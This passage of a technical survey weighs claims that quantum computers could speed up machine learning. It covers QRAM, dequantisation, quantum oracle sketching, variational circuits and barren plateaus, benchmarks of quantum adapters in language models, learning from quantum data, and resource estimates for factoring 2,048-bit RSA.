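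*QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) distinguishes active designs, in which outside electronics operate the switches during each query, from passive ones, in which the query travels through the device on its own. A query in superposition involves every address, so an active QRAM with a billion entries needs roughly a billion small control processors. Those processors could often do the whole computation themselves. For example, to compare two lists of a billion numbers, each processor could multiply one pair, and together they could add up the products in thirty rounds, taking about as long as one QRAM query.

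Jaques and Rattew extended this argument to a broad family of matrix problems, including solving linear systems. They found that with active QRAM, there is no quantum speedup for dense matrices, and there is one for sparse matrices only at intermediate sizes, where wiring is a constraint but signal delays are not. They thought this was probably the least realistic range they considered.

Passive QRAM would avoid the problem, but a device that runs without intervention can't correct its errors as it goes, so every switch would have to be almost free of noise. Jaques and Rattew found that every passive proposal they examined fell short in some way. Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the noise would be. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, note that solving linear systems tolerates much noisier QRAM than Grover's algorithm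 does, because it makes far fewer queries. A small QRAM would also be useful even if it took many resources to run, since factoring and chemistry algorithms can use tables of about 2^15 to 2^25 bits, but AI datasets are far larger.

### The recommendation-system case

For a while, recommending products looked like a practical task that met all four conditions. Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, considered a table of how much each of m users likes each of n products. They assumed that a small number of tastes, k, explains most of the table, so it is approximately a matrix of rank k. Their algorithm produces a recommendation in a number of steps that grows roughly as log(mn) times a fixed power of k. Readout isn't a problem because a single measurement supplies one good product, and the user doesn't need the whole list of predicted ratings.

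Loading relied on QRAM with a tree that stores sums of squares. For the list (3, 4, 0, 12), the squares are 9, 16, 0 and 144. The tree stores these four numbers, the sums of the two halves (25 and 144), and the total (169). A quantum computer can use the sums to build the right amplitudes one qubit at a time.

*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that a classical computer can use the same tree. The computer starts at the top, takes the right-hand branch with probability 144/169, then chooses again at the next level. It reaches each position with the same probability as a measurement of the quantum state would. The quantum algorithm had appeared exponentially faster because it was compared with classical algorithms that had no such tree.

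These samples can replace other quantum operations too. Suppose a program wants the inner product of two lists u and v, the sum of all the products uᵢvᵢ, which measures how similar they are. It picks position i with probability vᵢ²/|v|², where |v|² is the sum of the squares in v, and records

(uᵢ / vᵢ) · |v|²

The average of the recorded values is

Σ (vᵢ² / |v|²) · (uᵢ / vᵢ) · |v|² = Σ uᵢvᵢ

which is the inner product. If the squares in each list add up to 1, about 1/ε² samples give an error of about ε, no matter how long the lists are. Aaronson had already used a similar argument in 2015 against a quantum algorithm for classification, which took about 1/ε steps where classical sampling took 1/ε². Tang combined sampling with known methods for approximating a large low-rank matrix, and the classical algorithm also took a number of steps that grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's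 size.

Dequantisation means finding a classical algorithm that removes most of a claimed quantum speedup. Researchers later dequantised other machine-learning algorithms, including those for principal component analysis and some linear systems, but most of these results require low-rank matrices. For sparse, high-rank matrices, dequantisation results cover only simple operations, so the Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm keeps its exponential speedup on some systems.

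Polynomial speedups also survive if QRAM queries take few resources. Many quantum linear-algebra algorithms apply a polynomial to a matrix, and harder problems need polynomials of higher degree. For degree p, Jaques and Rattew report that the quantum algorithm needs about p QRAM queries, while the running time of a leading classical replacement grows as p^9. At degree 10, those factors are 10 and 1 billion. They conclude that, if QRAM queries take few resources, many quantum algorithms are still at least quartically faster than their dequantised versions. With active QRAM, this advantage disappears as well.

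Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, adds that dequantised algorithms seem to be slower in practice than ordinary classical programs that work directly on the matrix, and takes this as a sign that quantum linear algebra might still beat practical classical methods. That is possible, but the quantum computer would have to beat those faster ordinary programs, and it would still need QRAM.

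### Quantum oracle sketching

The strongest recent claim for quantum computing on ordinary data does not rely on QRAM. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can do three tasks for which a classical computer needs exponentially more memory. The tasks are estimating a property of the solution to a linear system, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and finding where an item lies along the direction in which the data vary most.

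Quantum oracle sketching reads random samples of the data one at a time and discards each after use. Suppose each of 1,000 addresses holds a 0 or a 1, and the computer needs to flip the sign of the amplitude at every address holding a 1. It can do this gradually, because rotating an amplitude by half a turn in the complex plane flips its sign. If the computer reads 100,000 samples, each address comes up about 100 times. Each time a sample shows a 1, the computer rotates that address's amplitude by a hundredth of a half-turn. By the end, the amplitude at every address holding a 1 has rotated by about half a turn, and the computer has never stored the list.

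The rotations are slightly wrong because some addresses come up more often than others. With M samples the error is about N/M. An algorithm that makes Q queries can afford an error of only ε/Q in each, so each query takes NQ/ε samples and the total is about

N · Q² / ε

If N is a billion, Q is 100 and ε is 0.1, that comes to 10^14 samples. At a million samples per second, reading them would take about three years.

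The method therefore saves memory, not time. The number of qubits grows only with a power of log N, whereas a classical computer using a similar number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to N. The proof uses data in which each useful piece of information is spread across separate blocks of samples, so a classical computer has to remember one block while it reads the next. It doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about the limits of classical algorithms. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, a classical computer with too little memory also needs vastly more samples. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice.

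Two of Aaronson's conditions are still assumed: the data must be sparse and the problem well conditioned. An item to classify must also not lie too close to the boundary between the classes. Readout is manageable because the answer is a label or a single number. The quantum computer can also produce a small classical model that labels later items.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated that, for film reviews and for gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers, depending on the classical method. The estimates come from classical simulations and the method's mathematical guarantees, not from a quantum computer. Even at the top of that range, the classical method would store fewer than 60 million numbers, which at four bytes each take up under 240 megabytes and fit easily on a phone. Zhao and colleagues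 expect that a few hundred logical qubits could outdo even extremely large classical systems, but that comparison leaves out the time needed to read the data.

In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tested a version in which a classical computer prepares the whole circuit in advance. In simulation, the method matched related DNA sequences with 99% accuracy using 8,192 samples, about half the number of short fragments in the data. The circuits were much less practical, since even a smaller test with nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed about 420,000 to 960,000 layers of gates after Markidis merged repeated rotations. Rotating the amplitude at one address involves all nine qubits, and each rotation took about a thousand two-qubit gates. A better compiler might reduce the number of gates, but preparing the circuit in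 advance also gives up the proven memory advantage. The original method needs a quantum computer that can accept new data during a computation and keep its state intact throughout, which current machines generally can't do.

Training a language model is a very different task. The proofs cover linear rules, while a language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them. Its developers can also store their data. Ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on a few disk drives. The memory saving would matter more for an experiment such as a particle collider, which can produce data faster than anyone can store them.

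The trained model is also too large to read out. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, has about 685 billion parameters, which take up 1.1 × 10^13 bits at 16 bits each. Measuring 60 qubits gives at most 60 bits, so reading out the parameters would take at least 180 billion runs, each with its own pass through the samples.

### Training large networks and running transformers

A less ambitious plan is to keep today's neural networks and run only their matrix multiplications on a quantum computer. Multiplying two dense N by N matrices takes about N³ steps by the usual classical method and about N²/ε by a quantum method that needs QRAM, so the quantum computer saves at most a factor of N. The matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model are roughly 16,000 entries wide. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 10^13 times as many operations on an Nvidia H100 chip as on an error-corrected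 superconducting quantum computer. Even with 16,000 times fewer steps, the quantum computer would therefore cost about 600 million times as much to use. The price estimate is rough because it starts from the rental price of a 27-qubit machine, but it would have to be wrong by many orders of magnitude to change the conclusion.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also compare every token in a text with every other token, an operation called attention. For N tokens, attention takes a number of steps proportional to N². A 2023 quantum algorithm by Gao and colleagues reduces this to roughly N^1.5 · √k if each token has a significant connection to at most k others, a form of the sparsity condition. With a million tokens and k at 100, the number of steps would fall by a factor of about 100.

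A fully quantum transformer would keep its data in amplitudes between layers and so avoid repeated loading and readout. But quantum gates can only multiply the list of amplitudes by a matrix, and a neural network also needs nonlinear steps between its multiplications. Gundlach and colleagues identify these steps as an obstacle to building whole networks from quantum linear algebra. Measuring the state after every layer would let a classical computer do the nonlinear steps, but it would bring back the repeated readout.

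Other proposals aim to speed up training as a whole. Liu and colleagues' *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024) offers the largest speedup. For a network with n parameters, its running time grows in proportion to the number of training steps and only with a power of log n. As Gundlach and colleagues describe it, the method needs very sparse weights, small learning rates and "dissipation", which roughly means that disturbances die out during training. Dissipation, like good conditioning, keeps errors from growing. Writing out all n trained parameters takes at least n steps, so developers could keep the full speedup only by settling for a much smaller output, but they need the parameters themselves to run the model on classical chips.

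A 2019 method by Allcock and colleagues instead estimates the inner products inside a network. Its running time grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of connections, which would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 16,000 in a network as wide as Llama 3. But its training time also grows as the number of processed examples to the power 1.5, while classical training time grows in proportion to the number of examples. If each of ten trillion tokens counts as an example, this adds a factor of about three million, so the quantum computer takes roughly 200 times as many steps as a classical one.

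In 2021, Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd proposed using the Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm to train very wide networks, because training them reduces approximately to solving a linear system. The time this takes could grow with only the logarithm of the number of training examples. They checked that the conditions for this speedup hold for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether they hold for machine learning in general. The method also needs QRAM, and it returns a trained network's answer to one question instead of the network's weights, so each new question would require solving the system again.

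Quantum linear algebra is better suited to choosing training data. Developers often group similar items in a dataset to remove duplicates and keep the most useful examples. A quantum version of k-means, a common grouping method, has a running time that barely depends on the number of items, and it needs to return only the centre of each group. Gundlach and colleagues consider it promising for datasets of trillions of tokens, if the data fall into clear groups and someone builds a practical QRAM. Better data could make training more efficient, but training would still run on classical chips.

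## Quantum circuits trained as machine-learning models

People designed the quantum algorithms for search and linear algebra by working out in advance how the amplitudes should cancel, and de Wolf had said that new methods of this kind appeared only rarely. Variational circuits seemed to avoid the need for such methods. Researchers build a circuit with adjustable gates and train it on examples, much as developers train a neural network, and often call the result a quantum neural network. If this worked as well as classical training does, quantum computers might speed up AI without new insight into algorithms, and the early writers' second premise would fail.

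### How a variational circuit learns

Training is a loop between a quantum device and a classical computer, as Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI meets quantum information*, describe it:

1. The quantum computer encodes the input, for example by rotating each qubit through an angle that depends on one of the input numbers.
2. It applies gates with adjustable settings. Some of them entangle qubits, which means that they link the qubits so that no one can describe the state one qubit at a time.
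3. It measures the qubits. One measurement gives only a few random bits, so it repeats the whole run many times and takes an average.
4. The classical computer compares the average with the desired answer and changes the settings.

The smallest example has one qubit, one input x and one setting θ. The circuit rotates the qubit by x, then by θ. If a reading of 0 counts as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1, the average result is

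f(x) = cos(x + θ)

To improve θ, the classical computer needs the gradient, the rate at which f changes with θ. The parameter-shift rule finds it by running the circuit with θ a quarter-turn higher and a quarter-turn lower, then halving the difference between the average results. If x + θ is 60 degrees, the two averages are −0.87 and +0.87, so the gradient is −0.87. This matches the exact value from calculus, −sin 60°.

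An average measured over M runs has an error of about 1/√M, so an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 runs. Each setting also needs its own pair of circuits, so a model with a billion settings would need two billion circuits and a total of 2 × 10^13 runs to calculate one full gradient to that accuracy. At a million runs per second, this would take about 230 days. Even one run per circuit, which gives a very noisy estimate, would take over half an hour.

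Classical networks avoid this with backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the network. It reuses the intermediate values from the forward pass, so calculating the gradients for all the weights takes only a few times as much arithmetic as running the network once. A quantum computer can't record its intermediate values, because measuring them would destroy the interference.

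Using a trained quantum model is also slow. Nair and Ferrie (2026) point out in *Local tensor-train surrogates for quantum learning models* that each new input requires more time on quantum hardware, whereas a trained classical model can run on ordinary chips with negligible computing resources. They propose building a classical model that imitates the quantum one accurately for a limited range of inputs. If the imitation works, the quantum computer is needed only for training.

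### Barren plateaus

For many circuits the gradient is too small to measure. In 2018 McClean and colleagues showed that this happens in deep circuits with random settings, and they named these flat regions barren plateaus. The variance of the gradient, a measure of how much it differs from one random choice of settings to another, shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. *Layerwise learning for quantum neural networks* (2020) traces McClean and colleagues' result to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

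Suppose the variance is 2^−n for n qubits. With 50 qubits it is about 10^−15, so a typical gradient is the square root of that, about 3 × 10^−8. The error after M runs, 1/√M, must be at least that small to distinguish the gradient from zero, which takes about 10^15 runs. At a million runs per second, that is about 36 years for one setting. Ten more qubits would multiply the time by about a thousand.

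A simple example shows how the training signal disappears. Suppose a circuit rotates each of 50 qubits by its own random angle and is trained to make them all read 0. Each qubit reads 0 half the time on average, so all 50 do about once in 10^15 runs. A million runs would almost certainly give no successes, and small changes to the angles would make no visible difference. If the score were instead the fraction of qubits that read 0, each angle would have a measurable effect.

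According to *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization* (2020), deep random circuits produce barren plateaus, noise can produce them, and scores that depend on all the qubits at once can produce them even in shallow circuits. *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) reports that training methods that avoid gradients can't cure a plateau, because the score hardly changes from one setting of the circuit's parameters to another.

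Classical networks can have tiny gradients too, but a classical computer calculates them directly and can easily represent 3 × 10^−8. A quantum computer has to estimate the same number from measurements with random outcomes.

### Trainable circuits and classical simulation

Researchers have found many circuits that avoid barren plateaus. In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) asked whether these circuits still need a quantum computer. They examined eleven families of circuits and found an efficient classical method for each, although some of the methods first need measurements from a quantum device.

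They attribute the plateaus to the size of the space in which a circuit works. The circuit's score measures the overlap between the input state and the measurement as the circuit transforms it. Both belong to a space that grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and two typical objects in such a large space barely overlap. A circuit can avoid the problem if its structure confines the relevant part of the calculation to a much smaller space. But if researchers can identify that smaller space, a classical computer can usually work in it too.

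In a shallow circuit with five layers of gates, each linking only neighbouring qubits, the measurement of one qubit depends on at most ten qubits, because the others are too far away to affect it. If such a circuit has a thousand qubits and its score adds up single-qubit measurements, the calculation splits into a thousand ten-qubit problems. Each involves only 1,024 amplitudes, so a laptop can solve it. If the input is a complicated quantum state, a quantum computer may have to measure it first, but it doesn't have to run the trainable circuit.

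Cerezo and colleagues based this conclusion on a survey of cases, and they name several exceptions:

- **Good starting points.** Training might begin in a small region with large gradients, even if most of the landscape is flat. Classical simulations can also become unreliable as training moves away from the starting point. Tests of one popular design, the quantum convolutional network, have not found this problem so far.
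- **Specially structured circuits.** They constructed a circuit that avoids plateaus and that classical computers probably can't simulate. It borrows its structure from a known quantum algorithm, and they call it highly contrived.
- **Other kinds of model.** Their argument does not cover quantum Boltzmann machines, which learn by preparing states in thermal equilibrium, or some models that generate new samples.
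- **Slow simulations.** A classical method can be efficient in theory and still take too long in practice, which leaves room for a smaller quantum speedup.

*Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) approaches the question through the functions that circuits can learn. The one-qubit model's output, cos(x + θ), equals cos θ · cos x − sin θ · sin x, which is a weighted sum of cos x and sin x. In the circuit, θ determines both weights. A classical program can choose each weight freely by least squares, so it fits the training data at least as well.

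The same approach works for larger circuits if the sum has a manageable number of known terms. The classical program doesn't have to work out which weights a given set of gates would produce. But a good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee good answers on new data, and the circuit's narrower range of weights might happen to suit a particular problem better.

Masot-Llima and colleagues think the best prospects are deep circuits with many non-Clifford gates. Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate, are easy to simulate on a classical computer however many a circuit has. Under a standard method, each non-Clifford gate can multiply the simulation time by four, so ten can multiply it by about a million. They also see potential in "shadow models", which are trained on a quantum computer and then run on a classical one.

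The proven advantages in these categories come mostly from problems related to cryptography, such as the discrete logarithm, which Shor's methods also solve. They show that a trained quantum model can beat every efficient classical one on such problems if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They are not evidence of an advantage on language or images, and a circuit that is hard to simulate can still be hard to train.

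### Benchmarks against classical models

Theory has not settled whether variational circuits can work well in practice, as neural networks did before anyone could explain why. Published experiments used to look encouraging. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) found 55 quantum machine-learning papers that reported one method outperforming another. About 40% of them reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

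Bowles and colleagues at the quantum computing company Xanadu suspected a bias towards positive results. They imagined 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models, publish only the best, and compare it with a single classical model. Even if quantum models really score 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65, the published quantum scores would average 0.74 without anyone cheating.

The choice of data can also mislead. Many experiments use MNIST's handwritten digits but shrink the 784-pixel images to fit a few qubits. At 4 by 4 pixels, about 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Other experiments only require the model to distinguish 0 from 1, which a simple linear rule does almost perfectly.

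For a fairer test, Bowles and colleagues selected 12 influential quantum models partly at random and tested them on 160 datasets from six kinds of classification task. They simulated noiseless circuits of up to 18 qubits and tuned the settings of every model. The classical competitors were standard methods, such as small neural networks, rather than the best available.

The classical models did better overall. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the simplest task, where a straight boundary separates the two classes. Removing entanglement makes a circuit easy to simulate on a classical computer, yet it often left a quantum model's performance unchanged or improved it. These tests were small, so they can't rule out an advantage at 100 qubits, but they show no sign of one emerging.

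### Quantum parameters in large language models

In May 2026, Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing reported a test on a much larger model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 8B. In *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters*, they added 6,144 trainable parameters to the model and left its original parameters unchanged.

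The new parameters form an adapter inside one layer, where the model represents each token as 4,096 numbers. The adapter divides these into 1,024 groups of four and encodes each group in the four amplitudes of two qubits. A trained gate with six parameters then rotates the amplitudes, and the quantum computer measures the result 8,192 times to estimate the amplitudes' sizes. Measurements don't reveal plus and minus signs, so the adapter reuses the signs of the original numbers.

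The main result was a small improvement in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Added parameters | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8.877 |
| With the two-qubit adapter | 6,144 | 8.752 |
| With an unrestricted classical matrix in the same place | 16.8 million | 8.585 |

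The adapter improved perplexity by 1.4%, compared with 3.3% for the classical matrix. It got almost half the gain with far fewer parameters, but this doesn't show a quantum advantage, because a classical chip can store and use the same 6,144 parameters. Rotating four numbers takes 16 multiplications, so the whole adapter takes about 16,000 per token, compared with billions in the rest of the model.

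Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter on classical hardware and calculated the perplexity there too, because measuring it on a quantum computer would have taken too long. They acknowledge that the circuits are easy to simulate, and they describe the quantum run as a feasibility test. IBM's 156-qubit machine needed about three minutes to process the first token and about four hours and 24 minutes for a full sequence.

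Even the 1.4% may overstate the benefit. The adapter trained on text that was 22% English Wikipedia, and the WikiText test also comes from Wikipedia, while the original model got no extra training. Scores on knowledge tests changed by less than one percentage point. Aizpurua and colleagues highlight two MMLU questions that the adapted model answered correctly and the original did not, but the overall MMLU score rose only from 69.3% to 69.5%. Adding 192 adapters improved perplexity by 5.45% but made the model worse at some reasoning tasks.

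They argue that future quantum hardware could be useful because a circuit can describe a large matrix with few parameters. They estimate that a ten-qubit circuit with about 2,000 parameters could represent a rotation that would otherwise need 524,000. But a classical computer can use the same compact description and easily simulate ten qubits. Circuits too large to simulate would have to overcome noise and barren plateaus. When Aizpurua and colleagues simulated today's noise on a smaller language model, going from two qubits per group to three raised perplexity about 35-fold and made the output incoherent.

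*Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from a partly overlapping team, included more revealing comparisons. The team replaced whole blocks of Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Their module divides 2,048 numbers among 32 circuits of eight qubits each. About 90% of its 145,281 trainable parameters are in a classical step that combines the measurements.

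In one test, they replaced a single block that the model depends on heavily:

| What replaced the block | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (original model) | 8.672 | None |
| Nothing (block deleted) | 11.941 | None |
| Quantum module | 9.309 | Average of 3 |
| Classical network with about as many parameters | 9.008 | Average of 3 |
| Quantum module without entanglement | 8.998 | Average of 2 |
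| Quantum module with its circuits fixed at random settings | 9.077 | 1 |

The quantum module restored most of what the model lost when the block was deleted, but the classical network restored more. So did the version without entanglement, in which each qubit needs only two amplitudes, and the version with untrained circuits. These last two results come from few training runs, so their exact order means little, but they are still good evidence that the benefit didn't depend on training entangled circuits. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage.

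They also replaced eight consecutive blocks with one module, which removed 16% of the model's parameters and kept perplexity within about 1% of the original. They had chosen blocks that the model could mostly do without, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. For such groups of blocks, a version without circuits came within 1–3% of the full module.

The circuits ran on IBM's hardware, but only for short outputs. Calculating perplexity on it would have taken about a million jobs of roughly a minute and a half each, or almost three years.

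### Learning from quantum data

The case for quantum computers is much stronger when the data are quantum states. A quantum computer might receive the state of a molecule, a material or a quantum sensor and process it before anyone measures it. In a conventional experiment, scientists measure each copy of the state separately and analyse the results on a classical computer.

Huang and colleagues proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021) that the quantum approach can need exponentially fewer experiments for some tasks. One method needs only two copies of the state at a time. It gets around the fact that some measurements interfere with each other. For example, reading a qubit directly (a measurement that physicists call Z) destroys the information that they would get by applying a Hadamard gate first (called X). In the algebra of quantum mechanics, this conflict appears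 as a minus sign when the order changes:

XZ = −ZX

With two copies, the quantum computer can measure X on both together and Z on both together. Changing the order now produces two minus signs, which cancel:

(X⊗X)(Z⊗Z) = (Z⊗Z)(X⊗X)

Here ⊗ separates the part of the measurement that acts on the first copy from the part that acts on the second. The two joint measurements no longer conflict, so one experiment can give information about both properties. A system of n qubits has about 4^n such properties, many of which conflict when measured on one copy at a time, so the reduction in experiments can grow exponentially with n.

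Huang and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 40 superconducting qubits and 1,300 gates and found a substantial advantage despite the noise. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) later proved that a noisy quantum device can keep an advantage even over perfect conventional experiments. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) applies similar ideas to sensing.

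These results concern how many experiments a learner needs, so a faster classical computer can't remove the advantage. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a learning task in which each input is a quantum state whose amplitudes are equal in size but have hidden plus or minus signs. A hidden rule pairs up the amplitudes, and the learner has to say whether the signs in some pair match.

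The quantum learner can work out the pairing rule from labelled examples, then use a circuit that makes the paired amplitudes interfere. The measurement result then shows whether their signs match, much as a Hadamard gate can reveal a single qubit's hidden minus sign. A learner that measures first has to choose its measurements before it knows which amplitudes form pairs, so it needs many more copies of each state.

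Danaci and colleagues allowed this competitor unlimited classical computing power but only one copy per measurement. Taking one measurement per microsecond, it would still need months or years of data to match the quantum learner at 30 to 40 noisy qubits. They extrapolated this result from simulations of smaller circuits with realistic noise and did not run the task on a device. They call the task contrived, so the result is better evidence that today's hardware could show an advantage than that the advantage would be useful.

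### Why text, images and code are different

Text, photographs and computer code are stored as bits, which a program can copy and read repeatedly without disturbing any of the data. A camera's sensor measures light to make a photograph, and a quantum computer can't use the resulting file to recover quantum information that the light carried but the sensor didn't record.

The quantum learner's advantage came from having only an unknown state, which no one could read in full. Loading the photograph into qubits doesn't recreate that advantage. If someone turned it into the kind of state that Danaci and colleagues used, with a plus or minus sign for each bit, a classical computer could still check whether two signs match by looking up two bits in the original file.

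A quantum computer could still have other advantages on ordinary data, such as the memory savings that Zhao and colleagues proved, but these don't follow from the results on quantum data. An AI that studied molecules, materials or quantum devices might benefit from learning from quantum states. But an AI that improves other AI systems learns mainly from code, text and the results of training runs, which are all ordinary data.

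## When useful quantum computers will exist

In 2009 the best programmable quantum processors had a few qubits, while published designs for a useful machine needed hundreds of millions or billions. The early writers therefore had good reason for their third premise, that useful quantum computers were decades away. The gap has since narrowed because engineers have built better machines and theorists have found ways to do the same calculations with far fewer qubits. The best-studied calculation is factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break the widely used RSA encryption.

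### Error correction and the threshold

In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, a December 2025 talk published by Quantum Frontiers, the Caltech physicist John Preskill puts the error rate of IBM's and Google's superconducting machines at close to one in a thousand two-qubit gates. Current machines can run circuits with thousands of these gates, but Preskill thinks a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions.

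Most estimates assume the surface code, an error-correction method that spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of physical qubits. It is needed because a qubit cannot be protected the way a classical bit can, by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown qubit to be copied, and reading it would destroy the interference. About half of the physical qubits in the grid hold data, and the others repeatedly check whether small groups of their neighbours are still consistent with one another. These checks detect errors without revealing the logical qubit's value. A classical computer then works out the most likely errors from the pattern of failed checks.

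The distance of the code, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. A larger grid has a larger distance, but it also has more parts that can fail. If the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, which is about 1% for the surface code, the larger distance wins and the logical error rate falls roughly in proportion to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

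Each increase of 2 in d therefore divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, which is a factor of ten when p is 0.1%. If a distance-3 grid fails once in 10,000 rounds of checks, a distance-25 grid fails once in 10^15 rounds. If p is above the threshold, enlarging the grid raises the logical error rate.

### What it takes to factor a 2,048-bit number

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a factoring machine in enough detail to show how all its qubits are used. Gidney, who works at Google, assumed a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, one error per thousand gates, and a round of error checks every microsecond.

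The calculation needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. Earlier designs held numbers of 2,048 bits or more in the quantum computer's memory. Gidney's design works with remainders after division by small primes, one prime at a time, and keeps only 33 bits of the running total. This saves qubits but takes more gates. The machine needs about nine successful runs to get the answer.

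1. **Reliability.** Each run takes about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds of checks. With up to 1,600 logical qubits, there are about 6.9 × 10^13 chances for a logical qubit to fail. Gidney set the failure rate at 10^−15 per chance, so that about 93% of runs would finish without a failure.
2. **Distance.** A grid of distance 25 is reliable enough. It takes 1,352 physical qubits, including some spacing. Logical qubits that are waiting their turn can share a denser form of storage, which takes only 430 physical qubits each.
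3. **Size.** The machine also needs space for calculation and for six "factories" that prepare the special states Toffoli gates use up. The total is just under 900,000 physical qubits.
4. **Time.** Nine or so runs of 12 hours take 4.6 days. Allowing for failed runs raises this to almost exactly five days.

| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
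| Dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Active memory | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace and factories | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Gidney rounded these figures up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack. A machine with perfect qubits would need only about 1,400, so more than 99.8% of the physical qubits are there because of errors.

### How the estimates fell

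In 2012 a standard estimate for the same task was about a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cut it fiftyfold, to 20 million. Gidney made the same assumptions about hardware for his 2025 design, so the further twentyfold reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. He saw no way to reduce the number of qubits another tenfold without changing those assumptions.

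In 2026, several teams proposed designs with different error-correcting codes or qubits. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar codes on atoms that lasers can move next to one another. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a kind of superconducting qubit that strongly suppresses one of the two basic types of error, so the code mainly has to correct the other.

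| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Superconducting, with distant links | Under 100,000 | A month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | Superconducting, with distant links | 139,000 | A week |
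| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | 11,000 to 14,000 | Years |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3 days |

The smallest qubit estimates can be misleading. Cain and colleagues assume that a round of checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than in Gidney's design. By their rule of thumb, a machine that does one Toffoli gate at a time needs about a hundred rounds for each, so 6.5 billion gates would take about 20 years. Their headline figure of 10,000 qubits is for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, which takes far fewer gates. Most of the team work for Oratomic, a company with an interest in atomic machines.

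In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) think a flat grid of half a million qubits, enough to break elliptic-curve encryption in about 20 minutes, is probably more feasible than the much smaller Pinnacle design. Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, and no one has extensively simulated its error-correcting codes or found an efficient way to decode them. Most of the team works at Google, which builds flat grids, so they may favor that design, but the missing simulations are still a weakness in Pinnacle.

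Gate counts are falling too. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search guided by a language model to find a circuit with 2,433 logical qubits and 0.98 billion Toffoli gates. They did not work out how many physical qubits the circuit would need. They also found that Gidney's circuit needs 36 more logical qubits than the formula gives. This would add at most about 49,000 physical qubits, which is within the slack.

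*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing devices have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits. In 2009, factoring required at least a hundred million times more qubits than were available. It now requires between ten and a few thousand times more, depending on which hardware assumptions are right, and the existing qubits are mostly not good enough yet.

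### What the hardware has shown

In 2019 Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip took 200 seconds to sample the output of random circuits. Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years, but better classical methods later brought that estimate down to hours. The experiment showed that engineers could control a system with 2^53 amplitudes well enough to detect the right pattern in its output. The chip had no error correction, and only about one run in 500 was free of errors.

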